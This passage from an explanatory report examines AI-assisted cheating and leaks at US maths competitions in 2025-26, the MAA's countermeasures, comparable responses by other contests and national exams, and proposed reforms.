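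Tatler does not report how many contestants saw the copy. The MAA automatically enters qualifiers for the first AIME, while managers have to request the second, so most of the roughly 5,500 participants probably took the first exam, not the one in the copy. The MAA's notice announcing the olympiad invitations does not mention a leak.

### Moving the olympiads to 29 sites

On 21 and 22 March 2026, the MAA held the USAMO and USAJMO at official regional sites for the first time. It chose 29 hosts, mostly universities and colleges, from more than 60 applicants. In its announcement, the MAA said it made the change so that contestants could meet others who shared their interest and experience a setting like the IMO's. The announcement did not mention cheating, but in its instructions to contestants the MAA called common dates "essential to maintaining fairness and protecting the integrity of the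 exams".

With so few sites, far fewer people need the problems in advance. If each site independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3%, compared with 84% for the first AMC 12 of fall 2025. Every site started at 1 p.m. Eastern on both days, and there was no alternate date. Contestants had to bring photo identification and could not take communication devices into the testing room or carry paper in or out.

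Tatler reported no copy of the problems from before the exam started, but they were on Discord 20 minutes in and soon reached platforms with a combined membership of 1,511. Tatler concluded that contestants could have seen the problems hours in advance, but these leaks would allow that only if some sites started hours later than others.

The main danger was outside help during the exam. Each session lasts four and a half hours, so an accomplice who saw the problems after 20 minutes would have more than four hours to write proofs, or have a model write them, and send them back. The contestant would still need a hidden device to receive them, so searching for phones and watches was at least as important as keeping the problems secret.

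### Washington's metal detectors

Danny Shi's site at the University of Washington bought high-grade metal detectors to find those devices and had nine proctors for 36 contestants. The proctors checked photo identification and made sure there were no phones in the bathrooms. Shi told Tatler that tips from contestants' parents, former members of the US IMO team and others had led to a push for stricter measures that year.

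To Shi's knowledge, nobody cheated at the Washington site, and Shi saw nothing in the scores to suggest otherwise. Some students "got scared and did not even show up", Shi said, because they realised they could no longer cheat. But at some sites without metal detectors, Shi said, students had hidden phones in bathrooms or smartwatches under their clothing, as well as those who photographed copied problems.

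The contrast is plausible, because this kind of cheating depends on devices that a metal detector can find. Nine proctors should also notice more than the staff at a site with little supervision, so the absence of known cases at Washington is better evidence that no one cheated than it would be elsewhere.

This is still weak evidence that the detectors made the difference. Shi was judging the site Shi ran, and Tatler does not report how Shi learned about the others, how many sites had detectors, or how many sites without them had no trouble. Washington used detectors, extra proctors and bathroom checks together, so its results cannot show the effect of detectors alone. Its contestants may also have been less inclined to cheat in the first place.

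Chance could also explain the result. If 2% of contestants nationwide tried to cheat, a site with 36 students would have no cheaters about 48% of the time (0.98^36), even with ordinary supervision.

The no-shows are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Shi gave no number and did not explain how anyone knew why these students stayed away. Illness, travel or reluctance to spend nine hours on proofs could also keep honest students away. The MAA could check by comparing absence rates at sites with and without detectors, and by looking for absent students whose AIME scores were far above their earlier results. Even if Shi is right, the absent students had already taken invitations that honest students could have used.

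Supervision on this scale would be difficult for the AMC 12. At one proctor for every four students, the first date in fall 2025 would have needed about 5,100 proctors. More importantly, the Washington measures address outside help, whereas the best-documented problem with the AMC 12 is the early leak. Metal detectors don't stop students from using answers they memorised the night before.

### The missing olympiad cutoffs

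The MAA published the olympiad cutoffs in 2025 but withheld them in 2026. M. Tip Phaovibul, a member of its USAMO committee, announced the decision in an online post, according to Tatler. The MAA did not answer the newspaper's questions about why it withheld the cutoffs or how it had set them.

Contestants, including a Lakeside student, tried to estimate the cutoff from self-reported scores. They used the highest index of anyone not invited to either olympiad. Some students with indexes below that estimate had qualified for the USAMO, and rumours spread that the MAA had handpicked contestants. Two students reported the same index, 378, but only one reported an invitation.

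An index of 378 almost certainly means 138 on the AMC and 12 on the AIME. The only other combination is 78 and 15, and 78 was too low to qualify for the AIME through the AMC. So if both students reported truthfully, they very probably had the same scores on both exams.

If only one of two students with the same index is invited, that does not show favouritism. The MAA may set different cutoffs for different versions of the exams, so the same index could qualify on one pair of papers and fall short on another. A student who took the AMC 10 was competing for the USAJMO, not the USAMO. The MAA also invites top-scoring girls as a possible route to the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, and Art of Problem Solving nominates a few students. The MAA could also have disqualified the student who was not invited.

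The contestants' method is also very sensitive to bad data. It uses the highest index of any student who was not invited, so one false report or one disqualified student can raise the estimate and make many legitimate invitations look suspicious.

Publishing the cutoffs for each version would settle much of the dispute, and would help cheats far less than publishing the detection criteria. It might compromise some students' privacy, since classmates could guess that a student who scored above the cutoff but received no invitation had been disqualified. The MAA has not given this or any other reason for not publishing the cutoffs.

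Manish Mishra of Random Math told El Estoque that withholding the cutoffs was "pathetic". He also wants the MAA to publish every olympiad qualifier's score, so that people can ask how a student with near-perfect AMC and AIME results got zero on the proofs. Publishing the scores might deter some cheaters, but it would also expose honest students to suspicion after a bad day.

### The November 2026 contests

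The AMC 10 and 12 took place again on 5 and 13 November 2026, the first time since The Free Press and Tatler published their articles. As of early December, there appear to be no public reports of leaks, no published scores, and no MAA statements about cheating or new rules for those dates. It is too early to treat this as a sign of success, because after the fall 2025 contest, the MAA sent its standard reply in late December and the two main articles did not appear until February.

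Local timetables suggest that the MAA kept its long testing window. The University of Houston's *American Mathematical Association(AMC)* page listed the 12A for 10 a.m. on 5 November, while UT Austin's *American Mathematical Competitions* page listed the same paper for 6:30 p.m. that day. Both universities are in the same time zone, so the morning group would have finished about seven hours before the evening group began. There is no suggestion that anyone cheated at either university.

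The scores should provide better evidence. If the top-1% cutoff on the 12A falls well below 150 while the average and the top-5% cutoff stay near their 2025 levels, fewer entrants probably had the answers in advance. One unusually hard question could also eliminate most perfect scores, so the MAA would need to publish the success rate for each question to rule that out.

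## How have other contests and exams responded to AI cheating?

Other organisers have tried remedies that the MAA has not, such as withholding a whole year's results and making candidates suspected of cheating sit a second exam. Most of these organisers were dealing with outside help during the exam, so measures that worked for them may do little against leaks of the AMC 12 before the contest.

### Withholding a year's results

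The Canadian Computing Competition (CCC), a programming contest for school students, is organised much like the AMC. The University of Waterloo's Centre for Education in Mathematics and Computing (CEMC) sets the problems, and teachers supervise the contest in their own schools. About 20 of the top senior entrants go on to a national olympiad that helps select Canada's international team. Many others hope a good result will help them get into Waterloo.

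CEMC published no official results for its coding competition in 2025. *University of Waterloo withholds prestigious coding competition results over suspected AI cheating* (Look, 2025) quotes the co-chairs as saying that many students had submitted code they did not write, "relying instead on forbidden external help". The co-chairs thought it would be unfair to rank entrants. The contest bans AI. A university spokesperson would not say how many students broke the rules or which tools they used. The students probably used AI, though they could also have got code from friends or websites.

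Two entrants told Look that cheating was easy. One remembered a single teacher watching eight students, with no strict controls on which websites they opened or what code they brought in. The other said that students could now use Copilot, an AI coding assistant, without leaving the program where they write code.

Withholding the results denied cheats a ranking, but honest students lost theirs too. Those in grade 12 could not try again the next year.

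CEMC published results again in 2026, but no longer included an honour roll for the junior level. It had also asked schools to consider recording entrants' screens. The recordings were optional, but CEMC strongly recommended them for students hoping to reach the olympiad. Schools were to keep the files for a month, and CEMC could ask to see them before inviting anyone. If there was other evidence that a student had broken the rules, not having a recording made disqualification more likely.

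Screen recording requires few resources. CEMC suggested free software that captures one image every two seconds, which keeps a three-hour recording under 500 MB, and its staff need to review recordings only for the few students in contention. But a screen recording cannot show a phone on the student's lap.

According to CEMC's *Results Booklet* (2026), nobody on the 2026 senior ranking list scored above 69 out of 75, and the average on the hardest problem was 0.05 out of 15. If many seniors had used a strong AI model without restraint, there should have been more high scores. But cheaters may have held back, or CEMC may have removed them before compiling the tables.

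The junior results look more like those of the AMC 12A. There were 176 perfect scores, but only 41 entrants scored from 70 to 73, and nobody scored 74. Cheating could produce that pattern, but so could good programmers choosing the easier level, which CEMC allows. Outsiders can investigate this because CEMC publishes the average for each problem and a table of scores and ranks.

### A supervised final

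The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) bans generative AI but has few ways to enforce the ban in its online rounds. One entrant told Look that students could take the contest at home, with no locked screen and full access to websites.

For the 2025–26 season, USACO cut its online contests from four to three and added a supervised championship, the US Open, on 28 March 2026. It invited only top scorers from the online rounds, and used the championship as the main basis for choosing who went to the training camp and who represented the United States at the European Girls' Olympiad in Informatics.

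USACO also began requiring US students who wanted a certified score in its top two divisions, gold and platinum, to start at noon Eastern time on the Saturday of each four-day online contest. USACO first released those divisions' problems at that time, so nobody could get them from a student who had started earlier. A student at home could still give the problems to an AI model.

Most platinum students also had to begin the season in gold and earn promotion again. The organisers wanted honours to be "independently earned on a yearly basis", as in other science olympiads, according to Harker Aquila, a California student newspaper. A student told the newspaper that the reset would weed out people who had reached platinum in "one lucky contest" but force younger students in gold to compete against former platinum students.

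USACO's published explanations for the changes do not mention cheating, so it may have had other reasons for them. The changes do reduce what a cheater can gain, because a high online score now earns an invitation to a supervised championship rather than a place at the camp. However, a cheater can still take an honest student's invitation.

USACO has called the season "somewhat transitional" and may give the championship more weight in future. Its summary does not compare students' online results with their supervised results. That comparison would be the best available evidence of how much cheating the online rounds had allowed.

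### Changing the order of the questions

The F=ma exam is a multiple-choice physics contest run by the American Association of Physics Teachers (AAPT), and the first step towards the US Physics Team. In February 2026, different students got the questions in a different order. One entrant wrote in a blog post just after the exam that their question 1 was question 25 for some friends, and that the answer options seemed to be shuffled too.

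El Estoque reports that students did not receive their individual scores from the 2026 exam, which left many confused about how they had done. Neither account includes an explanation from the AAPT, so calling either decision a response to cheating is only a guess.

Shuffling makes it harder to copy from a neighbour and makes a list of only the answer letters useless. It does much less against a leak like the AMC's in 2025, because someone who bought the problems and full solutions and studied them the night before can recognise each problem wherever it appears. It also doesn't hinder an AI model, which can answer a photographed question whatever its number.

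It also hurts honest students. The blogger expected the questions to get harder, worked through them in order, lost time on difficult ones and never got much past the first 18. Two equally good students could get different scores because one saw the easy questions first.

Shuffling the AMC's problems could also help the MAA trace a leaked copy to its site, if each site had its own order. A seller could prevent this by retyping the problems in a new order, which is quick with AI, but careless sellers might not bother.

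The digital SAT goes further by giving students different selections of questions. This makes each stolen copy less valuable, but stolen questions are still worth buying if the College Board reuses them, which may explain the sales on Chinese websites that The New York Times reported. To copy this approach, the MAA would need several times as many original problems, all matched for difficulty.

### South Korea searches for hidden devices

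South Korea had the clearest confirmed case of a candidate using AI in a supervised exam. On 15 November 2026, the top scorer in that year's national tax accountant exam confessed to using a hidden camera and generative AI to get answers. Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) reports that the candidate admitted cheating in both stages of the exam and that the government began investigating 528 categories of national qualification.

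The candidate's scores attracted suspicion before the confession. ABC News' *AI cheating fears spook South Korea ahead of high-stakes college entrance exam* (2026) reports scores of 397.5 out of 400 on the multiple-choice stage in April and 663 out of 800 on the essay stage in July. The candidate had discussed them in media interviews. Ordinary supervision had therefore failed twice, and the cheating came to light partly because the candidate sought publicity. An AMC entrant who wants a good score for a college application has no need for publicity.

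Prosecutors sought an arrest warrant on charges of obstructing official duties. A Seoul court rejected the warrant on 3 December because it saw little risk that the suspect would flee or destroy evidence (The Korea Times, *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam cheating*, 2026). The ruling did not decide the case.

The confession came four days before the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), the national college entrance exam, for which more than 550,000 people had registered. The government added 8,400 supervisors across about 1,300 sites. Proctors inspected glasses and put stickers over buttons that might hide cameras. The authorities restricted public Wi-Fi and sent emergency alerts to mobile phones nationwide, so that any phone hidden in an exam room would sound. The ban for cheating was to rise from one year to ten.

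ABC News' *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating* (2026) reports that global AI chatbot companies agreed to help with investigations after the exam, for example by looking into queries that contained photographs of test pages. This could catch students whom nobody noticed cheating in the room, but not those who used a model running on their own or an accomplice's computer.

The searches found devices. The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026) reports the ministry's count of 111 cases, 54 of them found through the phone alerts. Proctors caught only five people using a device. Under the rules, failing to hand in a device counted as cheating even if the student didn't use it, so most of the 111 may simply have kept a phone.

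IANS's *Exam misconduct cases in S. Korea rise 70 pc* (2026) reports a later count of 112 smart-device cases, up from 31 the year before. But cases of writing after the final bell rose even faster, from 25 to 127, and AI can hardly explain that. Thousands of extra supervisors were bound to notice more misconduct of every kind, so the figures don't measure how much cheating itself increased. The ministry filed criminal complaints against six people, including three accused of photographing questions with phones in the toilets.

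Much of the burden fell on honest students. *Education minister resigns amid backlash over CSAT anti-cheating measures* (Jung, 2026) reports that the day before the exam, the authorities banned students' own marking pens, erasers and pencil leads, and new proctors were still getting hurried online training. The minister resigned three days after the exam over the confusion. In *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026), one student said they were afraid that proctors would mistake ordinary horn-rimmed glasses for smart glasses.

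Jung (2026) reports in *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions* that after the exam, at least three students who believed they had perfect scores avoided publicity because they feared being accused of cheating. Honest students who scored 150 on the fall 2025 12A are in a similar position, and the MAA has published nothing that would help clear them.

### Mexico retests in person

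UNAM, the Mexican university that annulled about 3,000 admissions tests, introduced its online entrance exam in 2026. In January it defended the exam as secure, citing AI monitoring and human supervision, according to El Financiero's *UNAM defendió examen en línea meses antes de la polémica* (2026). By early June it had annulled more than 1,000 exams for cheating, and it later suspended enrolment of new students while complaints about the results grew.

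At the end of July, a technical commission reported "substantial changes" between online and in-person results and announced a supervised control exam that only some applicants had to take (Romero, 2026, *Examen de la UNAM*). A retest like this can expose applicants who had help the first time without requiring the university to prove how each of them got it. It can also fail an honest applicant who has a bad day, so a small drop in score should not count as proof of cheating.

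UNAM went back to pen and paper, according to the title of an NPR interview, *The AI cheating disaster that forced Mexico's top university back* (Peralta, 2026). That title may overstate the role of AI. In September the university reported 3,248 breaches of its rules, of 14 kinds, and the cheating it had detected included phone use and impersonation. It admitted that applicants had used AI but could not say how many exams it had annulled for that reason, because its statistics had no such category (Toribio, 2026, *UNAM admite posible uso de IA en examen de admisión*).

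Going back to paper would solve little for the AMC. Many sites already use it, and a manager can leak a printed exam as easily as a digital one. UNAM's change helps mainly because it puts applicants back in a supervised room, where AMC entrants are already supposed to be.

### What could the AMC afford?

The table judges each remedy by what it would do for the AMC 12, whatever problem it was meant to solve elsewhere.

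| Remedy | Against an early leak | Against outside help | Practical for the AMC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold all results | Removes the reward | Removes the reward | Cheap, but punishes everyone |
| Record screens | Little use | Catches help on the same screen | Only where entrants use computers |
| Release problems at one fixed start | Strong | None | Cheap, but hard to timetable |
| Shuffle questions | Weak | Very weak | Easy on screen, awkward on paper |
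| Search for devices | None | Strong | Not at every school |
| Retest high scorers | Strong, if the new paper is secure | Strong, if well supervised | Yes, for a small group |

A fixed start time would be the most cost-effective way to reduce early leaks. Schools in every state could begin together at 1 p.m. Eastern time, which in November is 10 a.m. in California and 8 a.m. in Hawaii. If the MAA sent on-screen sites their passcode at the start and stopped giving them a printable copy the day before, site managers there would have nothing to sell in advance. Most paper sites would still need about half an hour to print.

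A fixed start would require teachers to supervise during lessons, and some schools would drop out. Universities and maths circles that hold the contest in the evening would have to move it. Overseas partners would need a separate paper or have to hold the contest at very awkward hours. A fixed start also would not stop a leak from inside the MAA or one of its contractors.

Searching for devices at every school is much less realistic. At $3 per entrant, the first AMC 12 of fall 2025 brought in about $33 per school, plus a registration fee. That would not pay for much extra supervision. The MAA can more easily concentrate staff and equipment on a few sites, as the University of Washington did with metal detectors at the 2026 olympiads. Searches at olympiad sites protect the olympiad but don't make AMC scores any harder to fake.

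A supervised retest could protect the score itself. The top 1% on the fall 2025 12A would average only about seven students at each of the 29 regional olympiad sites. The MAA could make its top award provisional until those students took a short second paper. Travel would burden some families, and the MAA would have to write the paper and keep it secure. A smaller version would retest only students who did far worse on the AIME than expected from their AMC scores.

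## Are the top US math contests at risk of ending?

The contests do not appear to be close to ending. The MAA gave the AMC 10 and 12 again in November 2026 and has scheduled the next AMC 8 for January 2027. Javeri reported a fear that the contests' "very existence" was under threat. That fear combines three predictions: people will stop believing the scores, honest students will stop entering, and the MAA will stop holding the contests. Trust in the scores has clearly suffered. Coaches and students also describe lost motivation, but the entry figures do not show a large drop, and nobody who runs the contests has publicly suggested stopping them.

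### Do people still believe the scores?

Evan Chen, who coaches many of the country's strongest contest students, wrote in *American Masters in Mathematics 2026* that "we all know AMC/AIME scores are almost worthless now" (Chen, 2026). He made the remark in passing, in a blog post about a new contest, and offered no data. He was explaining why the organisers wanted a long application from every student. They did not know how they would choose if too many applied, and they did not trust the scores as a basis for choosing.

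If cheating explains the whole surge in perfect scores on the fall 2025 12A, only 10% to 20% of the students who scored 150 earned it, and "almost worthless" is a fair description of that score. The description is too harsh for a score of 110. Even if cheating caused the entire rise in the 12A's AIME cutoff, about three quarters of the students above that cutoff were honest. Cheating does the most damage to the highest scores, which are also the ones selective colleges look at.

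Dean Ballard, the Lakeside coach, is more cautious than Chen. He told Tatler that he would support no longer recognising the AMC as a demonstration of mathematical aptitude if the cheating continues or gets worse. No single body could do that, since each college, summer camp and employer decides how much weight to give a score. If enough of them ignored the AMC, families would have less reason to buy a stolen paper. Scores might then become more reliable, but they would be less useful, and honest students would lose a way to show what they can do.

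There is no public sign that colleges have gone this far. Tatler reports that MIT lets applicants submit AMC results as supplementary material, and MIT does not appear to have announced any change since the fall 2025 contest. That is weak evidence of continued trust, because an admissions office can give a score less weight without telling anyone. Finance recruiters can do the same. They have long followed these contests, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal article that Tatler quotes.

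Some programmes for school students publish admissions criteria that still include the contests. MIT PRIMES's *How to Apply*, the admissions page of a mathematics research programme for high-school students, lists four preferred qualifications for 2027 entry: qualifying for the USAMO or USAJMO, an A in a university-level proof course, attendance at a summer maths programme and a professor's recommendation. Applicants also solve a problem set, and shortlisted applicants may have to answer questions about their solutions in an interview. Applicants may use AI on the problems if they name the model, supply their prompts and rewrite the solution in their own style.

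The interview is a good safeguard because a student who bought a contest score would still have to discuss mathematics with someone who knows the subject. The olympiad criterion is weaker than it looks because an invitation is enough to meet it, and invitations depend on AMC and AIME scores. A student who cheated on both contests would meet it even without writing a correct proof at the olympiad.

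Other contests depend on the AMC more directly. Math Prize for Girls required entrants for its 2026 competition to have an official score from the November 2025 AMC 10 or 12, according to its *AMC Exams* page. A student who had competed in an earlier year told The Stuyvesant Spectator that the contest, held at MIT, invites the 300 highest-scoring girls on the AMC, and that even a small leak can take places from people who deserve them.

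People have distrusted particular papers before. After the 2023 leak, Brian Sterr, the maths team adviser at Stuyvesant High School in New York, told the Spectator that scores on the leaked papers meant little because nobody could tell who had seen the questions. He expected people to examine those scores more sceptically, so that students who missed the exam would not be disadvantaged. That would protect those students only if application readers knew which paper leaked and when.

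### Are honest students giving up?

Manish Mishra, co-founder of Random Math, told El Estoque that he had seen many students lose interest in competitive maths because of the cheating. His school teaches contest students, so he has little commercial reason to exaggerate this. Ballard said that knowing many others were cheating "would demotivate me for even bothering".

The students quoted in the press sound discouraged, but most have not said they will quit. A sophomore who had trained for up to 15 or 20 hours a week in peak season told El Estoque it was "definitely a morale hit" to see people with little or no preparation do suspiciously well, but urged others to keep competing. In 2023, after Stuyvesant cancelled its sitting of the leaked papers, one student travelled to another test centre to take the 10A because they felt safer with two chances at a good score than with the 10B alone.

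The petition *Respectfully request MAA to review and consider adjusting AIME cutoff threshold* warned that unfair results can persuade students that cheating is a better way to succeed than studying. This further danger would not show up in the entry figures, because a student who reaches that conclusion still enters the contest and buys the next stolen paper.

The available figures show a large long-term decline in AMC 12 entry but do not show a recent collapse. The 12A had about a quarter as many entrants in 2025 as the MAA recorded for 2005. The two counts may not cover exactly the same groups, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. Without figures for the years in between, there is no way to tell how much of the decline came before the leaks of the 2020s.

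Recent changes look much smaller. In an essay comparing contests, michael-hldr found that AMC 12 entry had fallen by about 5%, or about 1,000 students on a paper the size of the 12A, while entry elsewhere in the AMC had grown. The essay describes a clearer decline in Canada, where the Canadian Open Mathematics Challenge lost nearly a thousand participants between 2024 and 2025 and has not returned to its 2018 peak. michael-hldr attributes the Canadian decline to falling interest in contests, so a drop in US entry would not necessarily be due to cheating either.

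Demand for advanced maths outside school still seems strong. *After AMM 2026* (Chen, 2026) quotes an organiser of a summer maths programme who describes very low admission rates and unpredictable jumps in applications. Students may be losing faith in the AMC while remaining interested in mathematics.

These figures can't show how students reacted to the fall 2025 scandal, because students had already entered when it broke. The November 2026 contest was the first they could skip in response, and the MAA had not published entry figures for it by early December. Even those would be a crude measure, since they count cheats and honest students alike. It would be more informative to know whether younger students who narrowly missed the AIME in 2025 were less likely to enter again the next year than similar students in earlier years.

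### Could the MAA keep the contests going?

Cheating in the early rounds has not stopped the MAA from finding six excellent contestants for the IMO. The US team came second of 117 at the 2026 IMO, according to the MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO*. The result is weak evidence about the AMC itself, because the students had to get through several harder stages afterwards. Mishra said the MAA is succeeding if its only aim is to pick an IMO team, but that it has to protect the test if it aims to promote problem-solving.

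Universities also remain willing to help. More than twice as many institutions applied to host the 2026 olympiads as the MAA first chose, and the hosts included MIT, Caltech and Stanford. The MAA first announced 29 hosts, and by 18 March NYU Courant (2026) put the number at 31. Jane Street, a trading firm that recruits many mathematicians, paid for the new format, though the MAA did not say how much it gave. The sponsorship doesn't show that Jane Street trusts AMC scores, but it makes the olympiads less dependent on entry fees.

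The AMC depends on thousands of teachers who agree to run it, and the MAA could lose more money from tired teachers quitting than from discouraged students dropping out. In 2025 a site's registration fee ranged from $55 to $115, depending on how late it signed up, according to the MAA's *AMC Registration + Information*. An average school also paid about $33 for its AMC 12 entrants, so a school that dropped out would cost the MAA $88 to $148, as much as losing 29 to 49 students at $3 each from schools that stayed.

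Other schools besides Stuyvesant hesitated in 2023, when the MAA let each school decide whether to use the leaked papers. According to Sterr, Hunter planned to give the exam as practice, and Bronx Science gave it officially after first deciding not to. There appear to be no reports of similar withdrawals over the fall 2025 contest, though schools learned of that leak only after the exam and so had no reason to cancel it.

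If the AMC declines, it will more likely do so gradually than be abolished. Colleges would pay less attention to the scores, some teachers would stop volunteering, and people would use the papers mainly as good practice problems. The MAA already emphasises the quality of the problems. When Tatler asked how the MAA had selected students for the 2026 olympiads, the MAA replied that the competition's "deepest value is in the quality of the mathematics itself".

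### What would reformers change?

Petitions to the MAA have drawn fewer signatures over time. The 2023 petition about that year's leak gathered more than 4,500. A 2024 petition, *Immediate actions to uphold the integrity of AMC/AIME/USAMO Competitions*, has 1,279, and neither of the two written after the fall 2025 contest had reached 200 when last recorded. The decline may reflect resignation, but the 2023 campaigners also had a simpler demand, a new paper before an exam that was days away. People were still using the 2023 petition after the fall 2025 results, when one commenter complained about the 150 cutoff on the 12A.

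The MAA has since adopted two ideas from the 2024 petition, whether or not the petition influenced it. The petition called for releasing the AIME and olympiad papers on the day of the exam and holding the olympiads at a few sites. These changes affect a few thousand students at most. Similar reforms to the AMC would affect far more people, and reformers disagree about what to do.

They disagree even about whether to use paper. Mishra wants every contest on paper, with students' devices put away. *Stop cheating in MAA competitions*, the petition from December 2025, asks for a secure computer-based test instead, because printed exams have to reach schools in advance. Paper makes outside help harder by keeping laptops out of the room, while a test that unlocks on screen at the start is harder to leak early. Early leaks are the main concern for the AMC 12, so the petition has the better case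 there. But every entrant would need a laptop or tablet, which could force schools with large teams and few devices to turn students away. The MAA currently allows on-screen entrants one open tab, and a supervisor would have to enforce that rule unless software locked the device.

Limiting the contest to trusted sites would exclude some students. The MAA advises students whose schools do not offer the AMC to try local universities, maths circles and learning centres. Home-schooled students depend entirely on such places, because home schools cannot host. If only high schools and universities could host, as the 2024 petition proposed, a student in a small town might have nowhere to take the contest. The student campaigner who spoke to El Estoque would also allow "trusted centers", which is fairer, but the MAA would still have to decide which centres to trust.

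The Saratoga Falcon proposed that everyone take the AMC at the same time, with several versions of the paper if necessary. The December 2025 petition suggested separate papers for US and overseas entrants, which would let each region start at a reasonable hour. Apart from scheduling, the main extra work would be writing more problems. The versions would not have to be exactly equally hard. If the MAA assigned them at random to many students, the top 5% on each would be about equally strong, so it could set a separate cutoff for each version, as it already does for the A and B papers.

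Publishing names and scores is the least expensive proposal, but the hardest on students. El Estoque reports that the names of AIME and olympiad qualifiers have not been public for the past few years. Mishra believes that merely announcing a plan to publish names with scores would stop much of the cheating. But most contestants are minors, and a published result can affect them for years. The MAA could instead send a student's full record to colleges, with the student's permission, so that admissions officers could make the comparison Mishra wants without exposing anyone to online accusations.

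Another option is to let more students bypass the AMC, but that has also drawn a petition. According to *Petition to Change Criteria to Ensure Fairness in 2024-2025 USA(J)MO Qualification*, successful entrants in the USA Mathematical Talent Search could now reach the USAJMO with an AIME score of 9 or 10, and the USAMO with 11 or more. In earlier years, even a perfect Talent Search result counted as only 100 points on the AMC. The petitioners objected that an open-book contest is more vulnerable to cheating, and their objection is stronger now that AI models can write olympiad proofs.

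### The American Masters in Mathematics

The American Masters in Mathematics, which Chen was helping to organise, avoids many of these problems by being small. Its organiser, the Organization for Math Engagement and Growth in America (OMEGA), is a non-profit that was about four months old in March 2026 and had four staff, many of them part-time. Contestants meet in one place and have four and a half hours to write proofs for five problems, worth seven points each. Mathematicians mark the proofs and then discuss them with the students. Most of the remaining time goes to puzzles and other social events.

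Chen argued for the contest mainly on educational grounds. In-person proof contests are rare in the United States, and Chen thought it "ridiculous" that a student should need a score of 13 or more on the AIME before getting to write a proof. The contest was also open to students who had missed the USAMO.

OMEGA planned the first contest for Denver, and it went ahead on 22 to 25 May 2026 with about 200 contestants. Chen thought it went better than expected, despite a lot of last-minute work. Two of the easier problems were harder than intended, and the last two were somewhat easier than intended. Nobody had been sure the discussions with markers would work, but they were popular with students who wanted to understand problems they had not finished. OMEGA is already preparing next year's contest.

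A conversation about a written proof is also a good way to find out whether the student understands it, although Chen did not want the sessions to be adversarial. But the format is hard to scale. The first AMC 12 of fall 2025 alone had about 100 times as many entrants as OMEGA, and Chen doubted that OMEGA could have managed even 400. In the March post, Chen called replacing the AMC with the new contest a tempting idea but "not even on my radar right now". Chen's view of the existing contests had not improved by the summer. In a list of what is available to American maths students, Chen wrote only that the AMC, AIME and USAMO series exists, and offered readers a blank sheet of paper for the rest. At the end of the list, Chen admitted to a tendency to be "overly pessimistic".
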